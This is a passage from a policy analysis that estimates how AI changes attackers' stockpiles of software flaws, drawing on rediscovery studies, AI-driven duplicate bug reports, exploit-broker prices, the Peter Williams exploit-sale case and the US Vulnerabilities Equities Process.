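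Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that organisations already running decoys start collecting data on AI agents. If these organisations ran the same tests for years and regularly checked them against new models, they could estimate how AI's share of widespread attacks is changing. Like counts based on decoy data, the estimate would leave out most attackers who go after a few chosen targets.

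## Using rediscovery to infer what others hold

Attack lists, providers' logs and decoys record attackers only when they act. A flaw that sits unused in a stockpile leaves no such record, but somebody else can still find it. The flaws defenders publish are a good guide to the ones attackers keep secret if people who search the same software independently tend to find the same flaws, but they reveal little if such overlap is rare.

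### What an overlap can reveal

Suppose an intelligence service secretly holds 100 flaws, and defenders publish 5,000 in a year, including 10 of those 100. The collision rate is 10% for the year. But only 0.2% of the published flaws were in the service's stockpile, so someone reading the defenders' list would learn almost nothing about which flaws the service holds. Overlap is therefore more useful for estimating how fast secret flaws become public than for guessing which flaws are held.

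A researcher needs the secret list to calculate either percentage directly. Governments don't share theirs, and leaks such as the Shadow Brokers' release of NSA tools are rare. Most researchers have instead studied how often two people report the same flaw to a vendor. An evaluator who applies their results to attackers has to assume that an attacker and a defender find the same flaw about as often as two defenders do.

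The evaluator also has to assume how hard attackers search. Suppose two defenders search equally hard and each finds 10% of the flaws the other finds. An attacker with the same tools who searches just as hard would presumably find about 10% of either defender's flaws too. An attacker who puts in a tenth of the effort might find 1%, and one who isn't interested in the product will find none. The evaluator can use overlap between defenders to estimate what attackers would hold at a given level of effort, but needs other evidence to estimate that level.

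### How often two people find the same flaw

Early research on rediscovery came out of an argument about whether looking for flaws does any good. Eric Rescorla had argued that a program has so many flaws that an attacker is unlikely to find one that a well-meaning researcher has reported. In 2005, Ozment tested this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft had credited more than one finder for just under 8% of the flaws. That was only 14 flaws, and some of the people who shared credit may have worked together.

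Ablon and Bogart took the private research group's secret list of 207 exploits and checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and disclosed. The median collision rate was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, and the rate over the full 14 years was 40%. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before an outsider discloses the flaw, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted at most 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

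A few months later, Herr, Schneier and Morris published *Taking Stock* (2017), a much larger study of flaws reported to software makers. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) were reported by at least two separate parties.

| Software | Years | Flaws | With a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
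| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These figures are from the revised version of October 2017. The first version, from July, gave a widely quoted range of 15 to 20% a year, which CyberScoop reported at the time. For Chrome, it relied on labels in Google's bug database, but some of the flaws labeled as duplicates had been reported twice by the same person or by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system. The revision counts a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties found it. Google can be one of them, so a flaw found by both ClusterFuzz and an outsider still counts.

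The Harvard results probably differ from RAND's mainly because of who was searching. Everyone in the Harvard data was looking for flaws to report, often with similar tools, and some follow each other's work. If a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one component, others will look there too. In the RAND data, one of the finders was a private group that wanted to keep the flaws it found secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws and use different methods. Some take pride in never using automated tools because they think reading code by hand turns up flaws that others miss.

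Rediscovery rates also vary with the severity of the flaw. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay for bug reports, gave Herr and colleagues its own figures. Its most severe flaws had a second finder 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. If severe flaws are the ones attackers keep, a rate for ordinary bugs will overstate how many of attackers' secret flaws others rediscover.

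The two studies also observed flaws over different periods. Herr and colleagues could record a second finder only until the vendor released a patch, after which nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. Their 12.7% is therefore not really a yearly rate, although the paper compares it with RAND's. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month of the first report, and 10.2% within a year. The rate may have levelled off because the easily found flaws had already turned up twice, or because most of the flaws had been patched. A stockpiled flaw has no patch, so people can keep finding it. If the first month's rate had continued, 58% of the Chrome flaws would have had a second finder within a year. For unpatched flaws, the figure is probably between 10% and 58%.

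Both studies miss some second finders. Two parties found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one, so OpenSSL's 3.5% is probably too low. The security company Flashpoint points out that RAND probably knew only when the vendor learned of each flaw, not when the second finder discovered it. If the second finder was another spy agency that also kept quiet, the data would contain no collision. RAND's 5.76% therefore measures how often secret flaws become public, not how often rival attackers find them. Ablon and Bogart used public finders as a stand-in for adversaries, and called this a "weak assumption".

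### Two loss rates from one stockpile

RAND's two main results seem to contradict each other. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk of losing one never changes, the risk is 1 ÷ 6.9, or 0.145 a year. The share lost by the end of a year is slightly smaller, because fewer exploits remain to lose as the year goes on:

*share lost in a year = 1 − e^(−0.145) = 13.5%*

This is more than twice the collision rate of 5.76%, so an evaluator who put 5.76% into the stockpile equation would estimate a stockpile more than twice as large.

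Much of the difference comes from the denominators. Ablon and Bogart calculated the average life from 127 exploits whose flaws were either still secret or known to have become public. They calculated the collision rate from 192 exploits, including some that relied on flaws in products whose makers had stopped issuing updates, flaws that had vanished when programmers rewrote the code, and flaws of unknown status. At the end of a typical year, only 47.7% of these exploits relied on flaws that were still secret and in software that defenders were searching. Another 5.8% relied on flaws that had become public during the year. If the denominator includes only these two groups, the share that became public that year is 5.8 ÷ (47.7 + 5.8), or about 11%.

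Using a median lowers the figure further. Suppose a stockpile loses 2%, 3%, 6%, 15% and 20% in five successive years. The median loss is 6% but the average is 9.2%, which is closer to the stockpile's actual rate of loss. RAND's years were uneven too, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. The understatement is worse over shorter periods. The 90-day median of 0.87% compounds to only 3.4% a year. The 30-day median was zero because most months passed without a loss, even though others did find some of the flaws.

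The 40% is the share of all exploits the group had acquired since 2002 whose flaws were public by 2016. It isn't a loss rate either, because it includes exploits whether the group had held them for one year or twelve.

The 13.5% is a better starting point than 5.76%, but it assumes that exploits still secret when the data ended in March 2016 faced the same risk from then on as others did at the same age. These survivors made up 64 of the 127 exploits, and nobody knows how long they went on to last. For example, the method estimates the future of an exploit that was two years old in 2016 from what happened to older exploits in their third year and after. The true average would be longer than 6.9 years if the survivors were in code that hardly anyone reads, and shorter if more people had started searching the software they were in. Only three exploits had been under observation for nine years,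 so the estimate for the longest lives comes almost entirely from the model.

The assumption of constant risk doesn't fit the first year well. Under it, 17 of the 127 exploits would be lost in the year after discovery, but the group lost 26. A stockpile with many newly discovered flaws, such as one that AI has recently filled, will therefore lose them faster than 13.5% a year.

The 13.5% yearly loss also leaves out flaws that disappear when programmers rewrite code. The full data included 21 of these and 75 that outsiders had disclosed. Adding them in proportion would raise the loss to about 17%, although such flaws still work against anyone running an old version. Even 17% may be too low, since researchers told Ablon and Bogart that rewriting ends most of their exploits. A loss rate of 10 to 20% a year seems reasonable for a skilled private group before 2016.

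### Whether flaws are sparse or plentiful

These numbers bear on an old dispute about how many flaws there are to find. According to Ablon and Bogart, in 2014 Dan Geer thought flaws were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them, while Bruce Schneier, who later co-wrote *Taking Stock*, thought they were plentiful. If flaws are sparse, each one that defenders fix takes away a noticeable part of what attackers could use, whereas attackers can easily replace it if flaws are plentiful. Sparse flaws would also mean that searchers often find the same ones.

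A low collision rate could mean that flaws are plentiful, but Ablon and Bogart note that collisions would also be rare if flaws were very hard to find, however many there were.

A high collision rate doesn't prove that flaws are sparse either. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and two people each find 100 of them. If every flaw is equally easy to find, they will have about one in common. If instead 100 of the flaws are easy, and each person finds 50 of those and 50 of the 9,900 hard ones, they will have about 25 in common, all or nearly all of them easy. The overlap rises from 1% to 25% although the number of flaws is the same. So Schneier could consistently believe both that flaws are plentiful and that when one person finds a flaw, another probably soon will.

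Evidence from software that changes little gives Geer's side some support. Ozment studied the OpenBSD operating system and found signs that its supply of flaws was shrinking. A later study by Ozment and Stuart Schechter, which used more data, found that the decline started later and was less steep, but that people were still reporting fewer flaws in the old code over time. Most software changes more, and new code brings new flaws, so *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the supply as a pool that keeps refilling.

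Recent data on Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, fit a large or refilling pool of flaws. *X.js* (2026) reports that almost half of this year's security advisories for Node.js packages concern a type of flaw that the same package had already patched, compared with at most 10% in any year up to 2024. These are mostly new finds of the same type and need not be the same bug returning. Auditors with AI may be finding several related flaws at once, or developers may be adding new ones with AI-written code. Either way, attackers could often find more flaws of the same type after one was patched.

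An estimate of a stockpile depends less on the total number of flaws than on how many a searcher can find with reasonable effort. A better AI model makes some of the hard-to-find flaws in the imaginary program easy to find. At first this gives attackers and defenders more to find, and it may also lead them to the same flaws.

### What AI does to overlap

The most direct evidence on AI and duplicate reports comes from the Linux kernel. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in April that the security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier. By this spring it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. People using the same or slightly different tools were also sending in duplicates every day, which Tarreau said had "never happened before".

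In May Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained of "enormous duplication" for the same reason. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* adds that, according to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day.

Some of the rise in duplicate reports would have happened even if the new tools were no more alike than the old ones. Reports rose about 20-fold, so the number of pairs that could match rose about 400-fold, which alone could turn yearly duplicates into daily ones. But volume doesn't explain why duplicates so often arrive on the same day. A more likely reason is that many people run the same new model or tool as soon as it comes out. An attacker who did the same would probably find the bug that day too.

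According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Torvalds concluded that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". This is a sensible rule for handling bug reports, but too strong a claim about stockpiles. The security list receives only the flaws that people report, and the kernel is one of the most closely examined programs. An attacker could use a private model or examine a product that few others can obtain.

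Experiments can measure overlap between models more carefully. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used 95 published flaws that the researchers' company, AISLE, had found with AI in eight open-source projects. The researchers gave ten inexpensive models the files containing each flaw, without saying what was wrong, and let each model try four times. The best model found 65 of the flaws. When the models first received a short security briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 of the others.

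The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language of OpenSSL and most of the Linux kernel. So an attacker who uses a cheap model to collect flaws in web applications should expect to lose many of them because others will find them too, while flaws in C code should last longer. The kernel is an exception, perhaps because so many people now search it that more than one of them finds even the difficult flaws.

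These figures probably overstate the overlap in real searches. The models were told which files to read, but finding the right file in a large program is much of the work. AI had also already found every flaw in the set, so the results can't be applied to flaws that took unusual human skill to find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a similar test with six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. Even with the right files, GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and Mythos may have had a better setup or a larger search budget. Still, the results suggest that a flaw found with the strongest model can stay hidden from people using weaker ones.

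Even the same model doesn't find the same flaws each time it searches the same code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares pairs of such runs. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run were found in both. If the two runs found equally many flaws, each found 52% to 91% of the other's. So a defender who scans a program once with the attacker's own model might still miss up to half of what the attacker found. Repeating the scan or switching models helps. Simecek and colleagues could expect to find 68 of their 95 flaws by running four different models once each, slightly more than the 65 they got from running the best model four times.

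None of these experiments used flaws that attackers had kept secret. A more realistic test would collect zero-days that investigators discovered in real attacks and give models the software as it was before those flaws were disclosed. The models would have to search the whole program, and their training would have to predate the disclosure so that they couldn't have memorised the answer. The share of flaws they found would estimate how much of an attacker's stock a defensive sweep could expose. This estimate would probably be too high for the best-hidden flaws, because the test could include only flaws that attackers had been caught using.

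### More finds and a smaller stockpile

AI can therefore add to a stockpile and shrink it at the same time. Suppose an actor without AI finds 20 flaws a year and loses 13.7% of its stock each year, a rate close to what RAND's lifetimes imply. Its stock levels off at 20 ÷ 0.137, or 146 flaws. With AI it finds three times as many, 60 a year, but defenders' AI raises the loss rate to 50%, so its stock levels off lower, at 60 ÷ 0.5, or 120. All of these inputs are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

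| Flaws added each year | 13.7% lost a year | 25% lost a year | 50% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 146 | 80 | 40 |
| 60 | 438 | 240 | 120 |

If this actor alone had gone without AI, it would have held only 40 flaws. So it has good reason to use AI, even if attackers as a whole would be better off in a world without AI.

With 60 additions a year, the stock of 146 shrinks only if its annual loss rate exceeds 41% (60 ÷ 146). To judge whether stockpiles are growing, an evaluator therefore needs only evidence of whether the loss rate is above or below 41%.

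Today's evidence doesn't show that losses are above 41%. An attacker can keep using a flaw that a defender has found until somebody writes a patch and people install it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* treats patching as a queue that grows whenever finds arrive faster than organisations can deal with them. Anthropic, for instance, knew of patches for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had disclosed by November. Suppose defenders find 60% of an attacker's stock in a year but patch only a fifth of those finds by the end of it. That adds a loss of 12%, and combining it with the ordinary 13.7% gives a total of about 24%. The attacker's stock would then head towards about 250, well above the original 146. Faster patching could reverse this even if defenders got no better at finding flaws.

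Who gets AI first also matters. If the actor gets AI a year before defenders do, its stock first grows from 146 to 186. When the loss rate then jumps to 50%, the stock falls to 153 after a year and 137 after two. An evaluator who measured the stock too early could conclude that AI had helped attackers build their reserves, although the lasting effect was to reduce them.

Using a single loss rate can also make the estimated stock too low when some flaws last much longer than others. Suppose that 45 of the 60 new flaws are easy for other models to find and the actor loses 90% of such flaws a year, while the other 15 are hard to find and it loses only 10%. The steady stock is 45 ÷ 0.9 plus 15 ÷ 0.1, which is 50 easy flaws and 150 hard ones. An evaluator who followed one year's new flaws would see 42 of the 60 disappear within a year, infer a loss rate of 70%, and estimate a stock of 86. The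 true figure is 200 because the hard flaws accumulate over many years. High duplication among AI-found bugs, like that on the kernel list, is therefore weak evidence that old stockpiles are vanishing.

A smaller stock doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks. At a loss rate of 50% a year, flaws last two years on average, and one team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy with 12 months. An attacker who expects to lose half its stock within a year has less reason to save flaws for later, and may use them sooner and against more targets. Some of those attacks would be discovered, so recorded zero-days could rise while stockpiles shrank.

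## Reading exploit prices

Somebody may pay for an exploit long before anyone uses it, and the payment can leave a record even if the exploit doesn't. If AI makes exploits easier to produce, they should get cheaper, so falling prices could be a sign of uplift that attack counts would miss. But prices also depend on how well defenders are doing, how many buyers are competing, and whether they can now make their own exploits.

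### Who trades in exploits

Exploit sellers include freelance researchers, small specialist firms and defence contractors. Most of the buyers are governments and the spyware vendors that supply them, and brokers buy from researchers and resell. Software makers also pay people to report flaws, through bug bounties. The same researchers can supply both markets. A co-founder of the exploit company Azimuth Security told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that he used to report flaws to software makers and publish them, before he moved into research for intelligence agencies.

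Prices partly reflect how the buyer does business. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) compared the American and Chinese exploit markets. She found that American agencies favour large contractors, require exploits to be very reliable and stealthy, and often buy through middlemen who raise the price. China outsources more of the work, uses shorter contracts and keeps exploiting flaws after a patch is out. The two countries might therefore pay very different prices for the same flaw, regardless of how hard it was to find.

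Advertised prices are the easiest to collect, but each is the most a broker offers for an ideal exploit. The broker may never have paid that much, and a huge offer is also good publicity. Leaked contracts and emails show real deals. For example, emails stolen from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in 2015 show that it paid a freelancer $45,000 for an Adobe Flash Player exploit. But such leaks cover only companies that were hacked, and they stop at the date of the theft. Court records are more reliable about amounts because prosecutors have to support them with evidence, but the records cover only sellers who were caught and often leave out which product the exploit attacked.

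### What brokers advertise

Zerodium, a broker founded in 2015, published a list of the most it would pay for each type of exploit. Crowdfense and the Russian company Operation Zero later published their own offers. These are some of the three companies' top offers for phone exploits, usually for a complete chain that takes over the phone without any action by its user.

| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android |
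|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | $0.2 million |
| April 2018 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |

The 2024 figures come from SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*, which also gives a top price of $3 million for a Chrome exploit. Zerodium offered $500,000 for one in its 2019 list. In August 2025 a newer broker, Advance Security Solutions, offered up to $20 million for a way to break into any smartphone by text message.

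An evaluator should compare each broker's prices only with that broker's own earlier prices. Comparing Zerodium's $2 million in 2019 with Crowdfense's $7 million in 2024 suggests that iPhone exploits rose in price by about 30% a year, but Crowdfense's own top offer rose by about 15% a year from 2018 to 2024. AI can't explain much of either increase, because models couldn't do expert-level hacking in those years. If Crowdfense's prices rose by another 15% in 2026, that would only continue the earlier trend.

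Operation Zero raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million, but phones can't have become 100 times harder to break into overnight. The company cited "high demand on the market", according to Inside Telecom's *Privatized Cyber Espionage Scandal Shakes US Defense*. It may also have to pay more than other brokers because many Western researchers won't sell to Russia.

Real prices can differ greatly from advertised ones. Ablon and Bogart report that one firm's prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. Some of that gap could be markup, since Zerodium lists what it pays researchers, not what it charges customers.

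Brokers can also respond to a glut without cutting their published prices. In May 2020 Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two or three months because researchers had submitted so many. A chart of advertised prices would not show this pause, although a refusal to buy is better evidence of plentiful supply than a small price cut.

### What Peter Williams was paid

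The best public record of real transactions comes from a theft. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a part of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits and other hacking tools for the US government and its allies. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes how he stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, which the US Treasury later named as Operation Zero. In February 2026 a court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

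Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the terms of several deals from the court records. Williams, using the name John Taylor, signed a separate contract for each tool. The first, in April 2022, was for about $240,000, one in December 2023 was for $2 million, and one in June 2025 was for $500,000. Together the contracts promised him more than $4 million. If there were eight contracts, the average was about $500,000, and the five whose prices aren't public averaged roughly $250,000.

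According to the court records, the $2 million was consistent with a bounty that Operation Zero had advertised in September 2023, so at least one of its public offers was close to what it paid. The $2 million was a tenth of the headline offer for phones that month. The records don't include which products the tools attacked, so the change from $240,000 in 2022 to $500,000 in 2025 isn't evidence that prices rose.

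Even the contract prices overstate what Williams is known to have received. The buyer generally agreed to make a first payment after confirming that the code worked, and to pay more later if it kept working. Prosecutors could show upfront payments of over $1.3 million, about a third of the contract total, though he may have received more. In one case he also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. Support can include changing an exploit so that it keeps working after an update to its target.

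The tools were probably worth far more to their owner. Williams told the FBI that selling at least two of them had cost Trenchant about $35 million, over eight times what his contracts promised for all the tools. It isn't clear how he reached that figure, and his lawyer objected that the defence had received only a summary of the losses, and only the day before the hearing. A large difference would still make sense, because Trenchant could sell one tool to several allied governments, while an anonymous thief has to accept what a broker will pay.

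The broker could also resell the tools. Williams learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026) reports that the Treasury found Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. If a broker pays $500,000 for an exploit and sells it to four customers for $300,000 each, the record could contain five sales of one exploit at two prices. An evaluator who counted sales would overestimate how many exploits people had produced.

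### How prices can rise while attackers gain

AI has already cut the cost of making some exploits. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security company XBOW, directed AI agents running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. In six days in August, they combined three previously unknown flaws into a chain that could run code on a Windows computer when its user loaded a web page. The AI cost about $40,000, and Google paid XBOW its top reward of $250,000.

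Dolan-Gavitt said a Chrome chain used to take a team of four between six and nine months. That is 24 to 36 person-months, which would cost $480,000 to $720,000 at an assumed $20,000 per person-month. Comparing this with $40,000 exaggerates the saving, because the comparison leaves out the researchers' pay and the months of preparation. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete chain took two months. People still chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which flaws to combine.

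The cost of finding a single flaw has fallen even faster in one test. The security company Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, had seven models look for a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine that wasn't in their training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best early model spent $350 and 25 hours without finding it. A model available in July found it for $43, and by September one could do it for about $4 in 13 minutes. But Xint knew there was a flaw to find, while an attacker also has to pay for searches that find nothing. If one search in 500 succeeded, finding each flaw would cost $2,000 at $4 per search.

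If costs fall and many people can sell, competition should bring prices down. Defenders' AI pushes prices up by removing flaws before anyone can sell them. For example, XBOW had to use a spare because Google already knew about one of the flaws in its chain.

Chains are especially sensitive to such losses. If each flaw in a chain of three has a 20% chance of being fixed before delivery, the whole chain survives about half the time, so a seller has to build about two chains for each one that works. If the chance of a fix rises to 50% per flaw, only one chain in eight survives. A seller with one spare for each flaw could raise that to 42%, but would need twice as many flaws.

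An agency that buys exploits can also use AI to build its own. It then stops buying those, but probably keeps paying for the ones it can't build. In this invented example, ten agencies need exploits for both easy and hard targets.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy exploits bought | 20 at $0.5 million | none |
| Easy exploits built in-house | none | 40 at $0.1 million |
| Hard exploits bought | 10 at $2 million | 10 at $2.4 million |
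| Average price on the market | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| Total spending | $30 million | $28 million |
| Exploits obtained | 30 | 50 |

The average market price more than doubles, partly because the cheap exploits have left the market and partly because defenders have made the hard targets harder to exploit. The number of sales falls by two-thirds. The agencies have 20 more exploits than before and have spent $2 million less, but someone who saw only the market might conclude that attackers were running out of exploits.

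The price of an exploit can also fall while access becomes more expensive for attackers. Buyers want access for a period of time, so a useful measure is the price divided by the number of months the exploit is likely to work. An exploit that costs $2.4 million and lasts 24 months provides access for $100,000 a month. If defenders cut its life to six months and the price falls to $900,000, access costs $150,000 a month. The exploit's price has fallen by more than 60%, but each month of access costs 50% more. Spyware vendors already have to plan for exploits being patched. The Atlantic Council noted in May 2026 that NSO Group, an Israeli vendor, had reportedly kept several zero-day exploits and cycled through them as companies released patches.

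### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator can learn more by comparing prices for different targets. If AI is making flaws easier to find, prices should fall first for software that models are good at searching. Simecek and colleagues' tests suggest that this would be JavaScript applications before programs written in C. If hardening is the main cause, prices should rise most for products whose makers search them heavily with AI, such as Chrome and Firefox. A similar rise for neglected products would point to more demand, because nobody has made those products harder to attack.

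The comparison has to allow for buyers switching targets. If phone exploits become too expensive, some buyers will switch to exploits for routers or business software, and the prices of those will rise even though the flaws are no harder to find.

Contracts that pay only while an exploit works can show how long the parties expect it to last. Williams's deal of June 2025 promised an initial $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000, the last due in September. At a loss rate of 13.7% a year, a flaw has about a 96% chance of surviving for three months, so a $100,000 payment that depends on its survival is worth about $96,000. At 50% a year, the payment is worth about $84,000. The difference is too small to reveal much, but if the payment came after a full year, the two values would be about $86,000 and $50,000.

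An evaluator can't infer the expected loss rate from one contract without knowing how much the seller would have accepted as a single upfront payment. The payments may also have been staged because the buyer didn't trust the seller, who was an anonymous stranger. A change over time in the terms one buyer offers its regular suppliers would be better evidence. If that buyer began making a larger share of the payment depend on the exploit still working after six or twelve months, it probably expected exploits to stop working sooner.

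The number of sellers should grow if AI lets less skilled people produce exploits. The Atlantic Council expects AI to reduce the talent that vendors need, and only a handful of vendors have had the skill to keep producing exploits for the iPhone's operating system. If several new companies developed working iPhone exploit chains, that would be good evidence that production had become easier. Resellers wouldn't count because they don't need to find exploits themselves, as with the South Korean broker in the Williams case. A fall in the number of sellers is harder to interpret, because sellers may leave when exploits become too hard to make or when their customers start making their own.

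Pay for exploit developers can help show whether governments are building more exploits themselves or exploits are becoming harder to make. In the first case, government contractors should be hiring, and pay for people who can direct AI agents may rise even as the number of developers per exploit falls. If exploits are becoming harder to make, pay may also rise, but each developer will produce less. Pay is therefore most useful together with output. A firm whose developers earn 30% more and deliver three times as many exploits as before has become more productive. If they deliver half as many, its targets have probably become harder. Bug bounties and defensive security firms compete for the same people, so the evaluator would also need to check whether pay had risen by as much for defenders.

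Most of these figures are confidential, but governments know what they pay their own suppliers. An agency could publish an index of changes in its prices and terms for broad classes of target, without naming any product. DeSombre Bernsen proposes that the US government sponsor a vulnerability broker to simplify its purchases, and that broker could easily collect the data. The index would still miss exploits that agencies built themselves, and it would reveal little about prices in China or Russia.

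### Could governments run short?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor, thinks AI may soon leave governments with too few exploits. He argued this in an August 2026 essay, which the newsletter this week in security (2026) summarised that month. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) brought the argument to a wider audience in September. When encryption keeps police and intelligence agencies out of a phone, they often buy a tool that exploits a flaw in the phone. If Apple, Google and other companies can keep using AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, those tools will stop working and their makers will struggle to replace them.

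In a passage quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Green predicts that within two years major programs will probably have no flaws left that an attacker could exploit remotely. He worries that governments would then press companies to build in backdoors, deliberate ways around their own security, which foreign attackers could also use.

Some evidence supports the first part of the argument. Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview shows that a company can remove hundreds of flaws from one product in a short time. DeSombre Bernsen had already found in 2025 that zero-day exploitation was becoming harder and more expensive, and that different parties were finding the same flaws more often. XBOW's duplicate is a small example of such overlap.

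But XBOW also shows that Chrome was far from running out of exploitable flaws in August 2026. One researcher with a public model built a complete chain in six days, in a browser that Google and others had searched heavily for years. Google fixed those three flaws, and it isn't known how many similar ones remain. Repeating the exercise would provide the most useful evidence. If teams with better models and the same budget needed six weeks in 2027 and found nothing in 2028, Green's prediction would look right for Chrome.

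People on the forum objected that companies are also using AI to write much more code, which adds flaws as quickly as others remove them. One reply was that phone hacking mostly depends on flaws in low-level code, which changes more slowly than apps and receives more fixes than new features. If that is right, the supply of flaws could shrink for phones while it grows for most other software.

Prices could provide an early test of Green's argument. If it is right, phone and browser exploits will become much more expensive relative to exploits for less closely searched products, and buyers will accept shorter guarantees or go without. The broker lists can't test this yet, because they predate the essay. A shortage would also mainly hurt buyers who need to get into one particular person's phone. An espionage group that wants a company's files can often get in through a router or a neglected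 business application instead, and criminals can choose the easiest victims.

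## What governments disclose, and what leaks reveal

An intelligence agency can look up how many flaws it holds, when it got them and how many have since become public, so it doesn't have to infer its stockpile from prices or attack counts. If agencies published these figures for the years before and after they adopted AI, an evaluator could estimate AI's effect on at least one kind of attacker. Governments publish much less than this, and leaks have added a little. The United States has released its procedure and a few totals, Britain has released its procedure, and China has a public rule that makes companies report flaws to the state.

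### How the American process works

The US government created its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The process stayed classified until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years and exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to show that the government leaned towards disclosing flaws. But agencies had not followed the process in its first years, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, said that only the NSA was reviewing flaws then, and that it did so internally.

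The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, contains the current rules. It dates from November 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA hacking tools and technology experts had demanded more openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The charter requires agencies to submit any flaw they discovered after February 2010 that neither the vendor nor the public knows about.

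Suppose the CIA finds such a flaw in a router. It describes the flaw to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either telling the vendor or keeping the flaw secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object. The CIA's experts have seven business days to reach agreement with any agency that objects. If they fail, the decision goes to the Equities Review Board.

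The board meets monthly and has members from the CIA, ODNI, the White House budget office, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through Defense. Members vote if they can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the CIA should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. Each year, the board reconsiders any flaw it has kept secret, until the flaw is public or no longer a danger. Evidence that somebody else is exploiting the flaw triggers a new discussion by the next business day. The board can also choose a middle option, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing it.

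The criteria for disclosing a flaw include how many people use the product, how much they rely on it and how severe the flaw is. Members weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, and consider relations with companies and allies. They also estimate how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. Katie Moussouris, a former senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for such judgments. Even Microsoft finds them hard, because other companies build its code into medical devices and bank machines without its knowledge.

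A classified annex lets agencies withhold flaws from the board because of sensitive operations or agreements with partners. Zero Day explains that this covers flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement, which a seller will want if it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. Several buyers may hold such a flaw at once, so the risk of someone else using it is probably higher than for many flaws the board does review. Agencies also skip the review for flaws they find while responding to an incident and intend to disclose quickly. Statistics from the process therefore leave out some of the flaws the government keeps and some of those it discloses.

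### What the published numbers leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The other 9% included some that vendors fixed before the agency told them. The agency didn't give the total, so that 9% could be nine flaws or 900. It also didn't say how severe the flaws were or how long it kept them. The 91% figure could be accurate even if the disclosed flaws were all minor and the withheld ones gave access to most of the world's phones.

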